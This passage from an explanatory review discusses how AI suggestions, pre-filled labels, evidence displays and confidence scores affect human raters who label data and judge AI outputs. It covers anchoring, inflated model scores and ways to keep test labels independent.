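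The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues were more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists. After they saw the AI's second opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The design of the second screen may explain part of the difference. The AI summarized where it and the physician agreed and disagreed and commented on both views, and the physician then had to keep or revise each answer. The radiologists had to go back through a list of 33 findings they had just completed. Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing people only the disagreements, which would at least shorten the second step.

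### How independent is the first label?

Even if raters rarely revise, the first label is of some use in audits because it shows which judgments the assistant changed. It can also preserve a rater's doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice sharply reduced how often people withheld judgment, whether or not money was at stake. A team that wants to know which items its raters are unsure about should therefore offer an "unsure" option before the raters see the assistant's opinion.

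But a rater's first label isn't quite the one she would give if she worked without AI. Green and Chen found that people learn from the AI's opinions on earlier items. If they also learn its mistakes, as they may, the audit would understate the AI's influence. A rater who knows that help is coming may also take less care with her first answer.

The rater's opinion can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it used the answers anyway. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* describes a similar risk for AI judges when an earlier score remains in the text they receive. Teams can avoid this by running the assistant on the item alone and saving its opinion before the rater starts.

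### Ways to combine the two orders

A team can have raters judge a random share of its items independently. With 5,000 items, it might hide the assistant's opinion on 400 and show it from the start on the rest. If raters are right about 75% of the time unaided, gold labels for those 400 would let the team measure their unaided accuracy to within about four points. On some of the 400, the team could also reveal the assistant's opinion after the first judgment and count how many wrong judgments it corrects and how many right ones it overturns. The 400 have to be chosen at random, because picking difficult items would make unaided raters look less accurate than they are.

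Another compromise is to show the assistant's opinion only on request. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar design at Meta. Reviews took 5.5% longer when reviewers saw AI-written patches based on their own comments, apparently because they felt obliged to check the patches. Collapsing the patches, so that reviewers could choose whether to open them, removed the delay. The risk is that raters won't ask when they need help. In the "I don't know" experiments, people requested advice much less often when money was at stake. The team also ends up with a mix of assisted and unassisted labels, so it should record which raters opened the assistant's opinion on which items.

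A second rater can resolve disagreements without anyone having to change her mind. Berger and colleagues propose having one person and the AI judge each item separately. Their answer is final if they agree. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This method beat giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average. The tiebreaker chose the AI's answer in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, about twice as often as people given AI advice accepted it in such cases. She also chose the AI's answer in 53% of the disagreements where it was wrong. Using the same rounded averages as before, the gain over unaided people is about 8 points, roughly what accepting every AI answer would achieve.

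The method needs a second judgment on 22% to 49% of items, depending on the dataset, so part of its advantage comes from extra human work. Berger and colleagues also calculated the results by recombining existing human judgments, and no team of raters worked this way. The method did badly on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time and a tiebreaker was little better than chance.

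A team could instead show the second rater the AI's opinion and reasons. The first label would remain independent, and the second rater would have no earlier answer to defend. But she would be as open to anchoring as any rater who sees the AI's opinion before judging, so this suits items where the AI is usually right when it disagrees with people. Berger and colleagues tested only tiebreakers who worked unaided.

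Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, objects to both orders. In her view, people who review an AI's proposal tend to rubber-stamp it, while judging alone leaves an expert without support. She proposes that experts decide what information a good answer must contain and that the AI only check whether each answer contains it. For the Suez question, an expert might require the answer to say that French investors and the ruler of Egypt provided most of the financing. The AI could then check thousands of answers for that statement. This keeps the AI's opinion out of the expert's judgment, but it works only for requirements the expert can state in advance, so an invented detail that nobody thought to ask about would go undetected.

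## What happens when the AI fills in the label first?

Pre-annotation goes further than showing the rater an opinion, because a model fills in the form before she opens it. An entry might be a category, a grammatical tag on a word, a highlighted span of text, or a box around a car in a photo. In the Suez answer, the model might have highlighted the sentence about the British government and marked it "false." The rater accepts, corrects or deletes each entry, and can add any that the model missed.

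Teams mainly adopt pre-annotation to save time, but it can also make labels more or less accurate and change how often each label appears. Raters may save no time and still shift toward the labels the model tends to assign.

### Tagging words and diagramming sentences

Linguists were already correcting machine-made labels in the early 1990s, when they built the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with each word tagged by part of speech. Tagging by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's tags and gave an error rate about 50% higher, as Fort and Sagot (2010) recount in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*.

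Fort and Sagot tested how accurate a tagging program has to be to help the people who correct its tags. They trained eight versions on between 10 and about 38,000 sentences, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two people then tagged Penn Treebank sentences in a plain text editor. Tagging ten sentences from scratch took one of them about 7.5 minutes and the other about 11.5. Correcting the best version's tags took each of them about 2.5 minutes. Only the worst version slowed them down significantly, and a version with 81.6% accuracy, trained on just 50 sentences, saved about as much time as the best one. Fort and Sagot's explanation is that people have to read each sentence anyway, so fixing errors adds little time once they are fairly rare.

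The effect on accuracy depended on the annotator. The weaker of the two improved from 94.1% to 97.1% with the best version of the program, but the stronger one fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the version that was 81.6% accurate. Each comparison covers only about 500 words, so that fall amounts to about 12 words. The stronger annotator's errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot blame lapses in concentration. With the best version's tags, this annotator made fewer random mistakes and more systematic ones, such as calling past participles adjectives, as the program tended to do.

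Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) directly measured this pull toward the program's answers in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Five MIT students with months of practice analyzed 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. They labeled each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two (for instance, that "help" is the object of "need"). For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch, another reviewed it, and two more each reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that produces such analyses. Reviewers didn't know where an analysis came from, and they had to mark every line they approved so that they couldn't let entries pass unread.

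The team then scored both parsers against each of the three sets of labels. A parser's score is the share of words for which it gave both the right connection and the right relation.

| Labels used for scoring | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers were equally good by the human standard, but each appeared clearly better than the other when reviewers had started from its output. A parser's higher score might have been deserved if its output had helped reviewers avoid mistakes. To test this, the fifth student ranked the competing versions without knowing their sources, and preferred the human-based one in 57% to 64% of disagreements. That preference was 74% to 85% where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, and 52%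 to 58% where both parsers had given the same answer.

### Five raters, one suggestion

Much labeling work requires interpretation, unlike grammar, which has detailed rules. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested AI suggestions on an interpretive task with 410 crowd workers. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Raters ticked whichever of 20 labels applied to each excerpt, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on health decisions or "Mistrust or Skepticism" about vaccines. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

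One group worked without help. A second saw GPT-4's labels listed below the excerpt as "suggested tags," and a third saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI. For a fourth group, the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices on the form, which is the closest of these conditions to pre-annotation in the strict sense. The researchers also repeated the second condition twice, once with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and once on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

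The researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time, but they found no saving. On the New York excerpts, raters averaged 54 seconds without help, 66 with highlighted labels, and 78 or 79 with GPT-4's written list. The assisted groups also had to say how useful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra time. Assisted raters reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but on test questions with fairly clear answers they did no better or worse than the unassisted group.

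Raters who saw GPT-4's proposals chose very different labels from those who didn't. Majorities of unassisted raters chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed, while majorities of raters who had seen the proposals chose 81% to 87%. All five raters agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and on 38% when the form highlighted them. The label "Basing decisions on data" appeared on 4 of the 200 excerpts in the unassisted set and on 19 in the assisted set. A health department would conclude from the assisted set that evidence mattered much more to New Yorkers' decisions than it would from the unassisted set.

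A majority vote offers limited protection when all the raters see the same AI suggestion. Suppose each of five raters accepts a wrong label with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that at least three accept it is 68%. If that probability were 0.3, the chance would be only 16%. Voting therefore helps filter out wrong labels that most raters would reject, but makes those that most would accept more likely to get through. Agreement between raters is also a poor sign of quality, since the shared suggestion can produce it.

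These results don't show that the assisted labels were worse. The unassisted raters often disagreed with one another, and the study compared the two sets of labels with each other rather than with expert judgments. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped raters notice things they would otherwise have missed. But a team's counts of themes or opinions depend partly on which model made the suggestions.

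AI labels may influence experts less. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), five trained annotators labeled Brazilian television news with "frames," the scenes that words call to mind. The verb "buy," for example, evokes a commercial transaction with a buyer and goods. The annotators first worked by hand and later corrected the output of LOME, a labeling system based on a language model. On average, they accepted only 6.6% of its entries unchanged and deleted 20%.

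Their labels didn't become more uniform. The average document contained 81 different frames with LOME's help and 68 without, partly because people labeled more sentences with help. The number per sentence was about the same (3.7 against 3.8). The assisted labels were slightly less complete, with 91% of each frame's required elements filled in, compared with 96% by hand. LOME supplied only 34% of these elements, so its omissions may have influenced people a little. The difference from the crowd workers could be due to expertise, but LOME's mistakes were also easier to notice than a plausible opinion from GPT-4.

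### When pre-annotation saves time

The time saved depends on how long it takes to enter a label compared with checking one. Leaving out the time needed to read the item, which both methods require,

time saved per label = *e* − *c* − *w* × *f*

where *e* is the time to choose and enter a label by hand, *c* is the time to check a suggestion, *w* is the share of suggestions that are wrong and *f* is the time to fix one. With invented numbers, if a tag takes 10 seconds to enter and 3 to check, and a fifth of the suggestions need a 12-second fix, the rater saves 4.6 seconds per tag. But if the label is a box that takes 2 seconds to tick, a suggestion that takes 3 seconds to check wastes time even when it is always right.

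This fits the experiments fairly well. Part-of-speech tagging requires choosing among 36 tags for every word, so a mostly correct draft removes a lot of work. In the vaccine study, most of the effort probably went into understanding the excerpt, and the suggestions gave people more to read. In the frame experiment, nearly every entry needed a change. The average time per sentence fell only from 15.0 to 13.0 minutes, and it didn't fall on 7 of the 12 documents. Even that gain may come from practice, because the annotators always did the assisted work second.

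Pre-annotation can also save time when searching is the slow part. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) studied people who rate machine translations by marking the faulty passages and then giving an overall score. An AI first marked likely errors. It was set to mark too many rather than too few, because deleting a false alarm is easier than finding an error. Time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, annotation quality stayed the same, and there was little sign that raters followed the AI blindly. This is the most encouraging result here for people who judge AI outputs. However, an AI that marks more errors can lower the time per error without shortening the review, so a team should also measure the time per translation.

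When the AI marks errors in advance, raters may overlook the ones it misses because nothing on the screen points to them. Tagging every word doesn't carry this risk, since a wrong tag is at least visible. Earlier work that Fort and Sagot describe found that annotators tended to overlook names of people and places that the program hadn't highlighted. If the AI misses the claim about the Suez Canal but highlights two harmless sentences, the rater may correct those two highlights and move on.

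The effort needed to reject a suggestion also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 crowd workers checked carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Having to correct wrong figures, not just flag them, made workers more likely to accept them. Workers who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favorably, and these attitudes, surveyed a week earlier, predicted performance better than demographics did. To make rejection easier, a team could let one rater reject a suggestion with a single click and send the item to another rater for a new label.

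People may also check less when a model seems reliable. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found that annotators working on an Alsatian dialect adjusted their effort to how good the suggestions seemed. That saves time when the model is good, but its rare mistakes get less scrutiny.

### How a model's score rises without improvement

Suppose a team wants to evaluate model A, which labels chatbot answers as accurate or inaccurate. A is right on 800 of 1,000 test items. Raters working alone are right on 90% of items, and their mistakes are independent of A's. To save time, the team fills in A's labels first. The raters accept all 800 correct labels, but also 60% of the 200 wrong ones.

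The finished labels contain 120 errors, and every one of them matches A's answer. A therefore agrees with 920 of the 1,000 labels and scores 92%, although its true accuracy is still 80%. If *a* is the model's true accuracy and *s* is the share of its wrong labels that raters accept, its measured accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

provided that raters keep all its correct labels.

Now we add model B, which is better than A. B is right on 850 of the items, including 130 of the 200 that A gets wrong. Raters accept A's errors equally often whether or not B shares them.

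| How the team made its test labels | Labels that are right | Score of model A (truly 80%) | Score of model B (truly 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 90% | 74% | 78% |
| Raters correcting A's labels | 88% | 92% | 81% |

The two sets of labels are almost equally accurate, but they rank the models in opposite order. When raters work alone, their random mistakes lower both scores by similar amounts. When they correct A's labels, the remaining errors all favor A, and B loses points for being right where A was wrong. A team that switched to pre-annotation between two releases could also mistake A's jump from 74% to 92% for progress, even though A hadn't changed.

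Schroeder and colleagues measured a jump of this kind in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. Some of the increase could reflect better labels, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

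### Keeping the test independent

The safest remedy is to keep suggestions out of the test set. Raters can correct a model's labels in the training data, where there are usually many more items, and label the test items by hand. The training data may still contain model mistakes that raters accepted, but the independently labeled test set can show whether they do harm. Test items should go to raters who haven't already seen the model's suggestions for them.

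If even a separate test set is too expensive, the team can withhold suggestions on a random share of items. In the example above, A would score about 74% on those items and 92% on the others. The 18-point gap shows that the suggestions affected the score, but only 12 points of it are inflation. The other 6 appear because unaided raters make mistakes that lower A's score. To separate inflation from rater error, the team could have different raters label the same items with and without suggestions, then have an expert choose between the labels without knowing which were made with suggestions, as Berzak and colleagues did.

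Taking the suggestions from a different model helps only in part. The Turbo parser gained 6.9 points when reviewers had corrected its own output and 2.1 when they had corrected RBG's. RBG gained 5.8 points when they had corrected its own output and 2.8 when they had corrected Turbo's. Using the other parser removed between half and 70% of the increase. Language models may have even more in common than these parsers do. Llama had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.44 against the unassisted crowd's, so raters who followed GPT-4 would probably raise Llama's score too.

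Berzak and colleagues propose running two parsers and having people review the answers on which both agree and label the rest from scratch. This keeps most of the time savings and avoids the errors peculiar to one parser, which did the most damage in their study. But they didn't test the full procedure, and it can't remove mistakes that both parsers make.

The fourth remedy is to show raters the model's label only after they have made their own judgment. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *WhoSaidIt* at Duolingo, the language-learning company. Duolingo's app gives sentences to cartoon characters, so the company needs to know what each sentence implies about its speaker. For example, "My grandchildren are playing a lot" requires an elderly character. The team started with about 195,000 short texts that had inconsistent labels, and relabeled a selection in 11 languages.

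The team first asked GPT-4o to look for patterns in samples of the old labels, and experts used the results to write more detailed guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then labeled a larger set of texts. From these, the team picked about twice as many texts where Claude disagreed with the old labels as texts where it agreed. One trained annotator per language relabeled the selection without seeing Claude's answers. A senior expert then checked a random sample and selected disagreements between Claude and the annotators, keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

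The comparison was useful because people had missed a lot. In the selected texts, they were usually right when they assigned an attribute, but they often found only about half of the cases where it applied. Claude noticed some that people had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which counts as evidence of a vegetarian speaker under the guidelines. The figure of one half exaggerates the problem in the full collection because the team deliberately picked disputed texts and changed some definitions along the way.

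Revealing the model's answers late doesn't make the labels completely independent of it. With only two possible labels, a reviewer who changes a disputed one always changes it to the model's answer. If the annotator and the model make the same mistake, there is no dispute to review. The random checks at Duolingo matter because they can catch mistakes that the annotator and Claude share. In the example with models A and B, an expert who settled every disagreement between A and the unaided raters correctly would leave 98% of the labels right. A would score 82% and B 84%, so both scores would be close to the truth and in the right order. A less careful expert who tended to side with A would inflate A's score again.

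Gao and colleagues also advise caution about Claude's scores on the finished data, because Claude helped choose the texts. GPT-4o had some influence through the guidelines, even though no annotator saw its answer to a particular item. The project had no comparison group that started from filled-in labels, so it can't show how much bias the late reveal prevented. Duolingo's big time saving came from a different step, in which the team turned its guidelines into instructions for a model. The model now does in about three hours a labeling job that used to take people two weeks.

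## What should the assistant show the rater?

Before an assistant labels the Suez answer, it produces a list of claims, search results, a few quotations and an argument. A team can show the rater any of these, with or without the label.

| What the rater sees | In the Suez example | How it can help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged location | The sentence about the British government, highlighted | She doesn't have to search eight paragraphs | She may assume the rest has been checked |
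| Evidence | Quotations about who bought the canal company's shares | She can judge the claim herself | The quotations may be selective or irrelevant |
| Reasoning | "Britain bought its shares after the canal opened" | It connects the evidence to the claim | A fluent argument can hide a wrong step |
| Verdict | "Inaccurate" | It is quick to use, and often right | She may simply copy it |
| Confidence | "61%" | She knows when to check more carefully | The number may be wrong, or she may misread it |
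| Severity | "Major error" | She can start with the worst flaws | She may skip a serious flaw marked as minor |
| Arguments for both sides | One case for "accurate," one for "inaccurate" | Each exposes weaknesses in the other | She has more to read, and the false case may be more persuasive |

Most experiments on these choices use fact-checks or predictions, where the AI reaches a conclusion about the item, rather than critiques proper.

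### Ten groups, one fact-checker

In the most direct comparison, Jain and colleagues divided crowd workers into ten non-overlapping groups of about 72 people each. A typical participant rated about 36 sentences. The main analysis covers the 280 low-confidence sentences that routing would send to people.

One group worked without assistance. Eight saw different combinations of the following parts of the AI's fact-check:

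- the search queries and results;
- evidence, meaning word-for-word quotations that the AI had selected from the results;
- reasoning, which listed the claims in the sentence and explained how the evidence bore on each;
- verdicts on the claims, the whole sentence or both;
- confidence, given as a word and a percentage, such as "low (65%)."

The tenth group saw two full fact-checks without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. All the assisted groups read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

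| Display | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | Significantly worse |
| Two opposed fact-checks | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

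Search results with evidence were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy, probably by six points. The paper gives unassisted accuracy as 67.3% in its text but 69.3% in a figure caption, and the higher number would make the gain four points. The lower number is probably correct, because the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and weighting the table's two unassisted figures by how often the AI was right or wrong gives 67.4%.

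The result is also less certain than its *p*-value of 0.023 suggests, because Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the baseline and didn't adjust for multiple comparisons. If none of the displays had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of at least one *p*-value that low.

The evidence for harm from verdicts is stronger. When raters saw both reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong must have fallen to about 45%, judging by the other figures in that row. The drop was significant (*p* < 0.001), and a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent it. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters significantly less accurate on these sentences, whereas a verdict alone had no significant effect. That is odd, since the AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%. Raters apparently didn't treat low confidence as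 a reason to ignore the verdict.

The opposed fact-checks neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong, so raters may have ignored them. They contained twice as much text as the next-longest display, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. Reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Evidence raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. If these effects were the same on other sentences, verdicts would become the better choice once the AI was right about three-quarters of the time. But a team would usually leave such items to the AI. In a later round, some displays beat evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, but the AI alone was even more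 accurate.

### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people because they needed more ratings per sentence to find out what evidence adds to routing. The majority vote of these assisted raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's labels for the other sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when unassisted raters judged the routed sentences.

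However, people from the earlier experiments could take part again, and the unassisted ratings came from the first round. The two-point gain therefore mixes the effects of evidence and practice. Individual raters with evidence scored 75.1% on the routed sentences in this round, while practiced raters without help scored 74.1% on them in the last round.

That last round is a fairer test, because all its groups drew on the same pool of practiced raters at the same time. About 470 people took part in each group, and together they rated all 1,918 sentences. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and accuracy with routing was 90.5% when raters saw it and 90.3% when they didn't. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the routed sentences (70.0% against 74.1%), and accuracy with routing fell to 88.9%.

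A display that helps new raters may thus be useless or harmful a few weeks later. This is another reason to keep some items unassisted as raters gain experience.

### Evidence for every answer

"Evaluative AI," proposed by the computer scientist Tim Miller, also hides the verdict and keeps the evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which an AI gives an answer and then justifies it. An evaluative assistant presents evidence for and against each possible answer, without recommending one, and leaves the person to choose.

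Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this with 302 crowd workers who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. For each feature and price class, a statistical model calculated a weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature, given this price class) / P(feature, given any other class) ]

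Suppose 40% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 10% of the rest. Being old is four times as common among low-priced houses, so the logarithm of that ratio is positive and age counts in favor of "low." A negative weight counts against a price class, and a weight of zero counts neither for nor against it.

One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw only that evidence. The evaluative group saw the evidence about all three prices, also without a prediction.

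| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Chose a different answer when the model was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in an answer and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The evaluative group scored significantly better than either of the other groups and took no longer. Showing people evidence without naming the prediction it supported worked badly, apparently because they couldn't tell what it was evidence for, and many relied on their own knowledge of houses instead.

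The model was wrong on half of the 12 houses, which favors any display that makes people less likely to follow it. Compared with the group that saw predictions, the evaluative group followed wrong answers about 21 points less often and rejected right ones about 7 points more often. At those rates, even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer had chosen the correct price instead, the evaluative display would produce fewer correct answers than showing predictions if the model were right more than about 76% of the time.

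In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained their choices in writing. Those in the evaluative condition referred to the evidence more often, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But they also followed misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high." Everyone chose "medium," but the house had sold for a high price. An assistant that withholds its verdict can still mislead people by the evidence it chooses to show.

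Showing several sides may have helped here and not in the DeepMind study because this was a prediction task with six short entries per answer. A rater comparing two long fact-checks has far more to read.

### Marking the place

A critique has to direct the rater to the flaw, either by highlighting words in the output or by describing the problem in a separate list. Highlights can save time. In *HoT* (2025), people checking AI answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions were about 15 seconds faster when highlights marked the facts the answer relied on. But these highlights showed support for the answer rather than suspected errors, and earlier work cited in the paper found that poor highlights make people less accurate.

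Highlighting the words a model is unsure of is riskier. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four of them. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. Each of the others saw either a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

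People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). The two effects canceled out, and none of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

The diagram didn't affect agreement, but it made people check less. People who saw it opened the AI's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI seemed to have summarized all the key information. Since the three displays also used different measures of uncertainty, we can't tell from the experiment whether the level of detail caused these differences.

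*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that when some passages are highlighted, readers may reasonably infer that someone has checked the rest. Methods that compare repeated answers also leave a false claim unmarked if the model makes it every time. The paper's warning is not an experimental result, but it fits the finding that annotators overlook names a program hasn't highlighted.

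*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports that teaching assistants who graded essays with AI help easily corrected the AI when it wrongly said an essay lacked something the grading criteria required, but found it harder to notice when it wrongly marked a criterion as satisfied. This is one of the few findings on something close to AI-written critiques, and it supports Zouhar and colleagues' choice to have their AI flag too much rather than too little.

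A flag can also point to a real problem but describe it wrongly. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that models often labeled contradictory statements as merely incoherent and sometimes flagged harmless rounding as misleading. A rater who checks only whether the description is right might dismiss a real flaw, so a team could ask her to judge the passage and the description separately.

Nobody seems to have compared inline highlights with a separate list of the same critiques. Highlights save the rater from matching each critique to a passage, but a list can include omissions, which have no passage to highlight. Numbered highlights linked to a short list would have both advantages.

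### How many flaws to show, and how much to write

Like the settings of CriticGPT, AI reviewers of scientific papers differ in how many flaws they find and how many they invent. In *PRISM* (2026), a system called Reviewer2 found 64% of critical flaws and 47% of minor ones, while human reviewers found 31% and 25%. About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported were invented, compared with about 16% for another system, CycleReviewer.

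All the invented flaws in that study were minor, which is a good reason to put critical flaws first. A rater who runs out of time will then have read the most serious complaints and the fewest false ones. But the study looked at critiques of papers, and it didn't test whether this order helps readers.

A long list of AI comments may also draw the rater's attention to details. AI systems wrote 61% of the comments on papers that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared, but people wrote 80% of the comments about novelty or the paper as a whole. A rater who works through 20 AI comments on tables and formulas could forget to check whether the output answers the question.

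Extra material can hinder raters even when it is relevant. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users looked for flaws in an AI's data analyses. In one task, the AI should have compared a range of prices but tried only one. Eight of nine participants noticed this when the answer set out the AI's steps clearly, but only four of nine did when the display also listed alternative methods. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. However, two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical, and in other tasks alternatives often had little effect even when they pointed directly at the flaw.

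Organizing what the rater sees may work better than adding to it. *ExCritique* (2026) is a visual tool that helps people auditing AI explanations find patterns across many examples. They identified an average of 2.44 potential issues with it and 1.69 with a simpler tool, while looking at about the same number of examples. Some of those issues may have been false alarms.

The evidence on length is weaker still. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged 15 AI answers to reasoning questions, each with an explanation of 42 to 150 words. Seven answers had a wrong conclusion. The professionals had an estimated 54% chance of spotting the error in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones.

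The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so each estimate rests on only a few questions, and those in the middle group may have been easier. The participants were also judging the explanations themselves, so the result concerns the length of the item being rated rather than the length of a critique about it. A team would have to give different raters short and long versions of the same critique to learn how long its critiques should be.

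### What "85% confident" means to a reader

Another problem with confidence scores is that people interpret them differently. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work.

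The team then showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, physics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, icons for its sources, icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, or nothing extra.

On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked high-confidence scored 3.77 and those marked low-confidence scored 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The confidence signal, which the researchers assigned regardless of correctness, therefore influenced people about as much as correctness itself did.

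The wording made little difference. People trusted the chatbot slightly more when they saw a label than when they saw a percentage, but perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between individual formats. The participants were chatbot users giving their impression of one answer. Raters who use the same scale every day could learn what it means, especially if the team explains it and shows them how often the assistant is right at each level.

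Three confidence levels may be too many if people treat two of them alike. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), people made shutdown decisions from forecasts, and their responses to medium and high confidence rarely differed at the lower levels of risk. A team that wants raters to check medium-confidence items should therefore tell them to.

Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain. Their confidence did not depend on whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither.

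Better wording can't fix cases that are hard for both the AI and the rater. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations but didn't improve their decisions, because the cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for people. It also describes work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence. This is another reason to give raters feedback from gold labels.

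## Does questioning the assistant beat reading a fixed critique?

A rater can't get answers to follow-up questions from a critique written in advance. Suppose the critique says that the fifth paragraph of the Suez answer wrongly credits the British government with paying for the canal. She reads it, perhaps looks something up, and records a label. With a chat window, she could also ask which source names the investors, or when Britain bought its shares. She could even ask about a date in the second paragraph that looked wrong to her but isn't mentioned in the critique.

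Questioning the assistant lets a rater clarify or challenge what it has written and pursue her own suspicions, but it takes longer than reading a fixed critique. Two raters who ask different questions also see different evidence, so when they disagree, the team can't easily tell whether the item or the conversation caused the disagreement. And if the assistant is wrong, it has several chances to convince the rater instead of one.

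If questioning the assistant only makes the rater defer to it more often, it helps only if the assistant is the better judge, as with showing the AI's opinion first. To do more than increase deference, her questions have to help her tell the assistant's good advice from its bad advice.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people at a data-labeling company a chat window and 100 hard multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU collection. The other answered QuALITY questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. The assistant was an Anthropic chatbot that often made mistakes. Participants decided what to ask it and could press a reset button to clear its memory of the conversation.

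| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined answers of four people chatting with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

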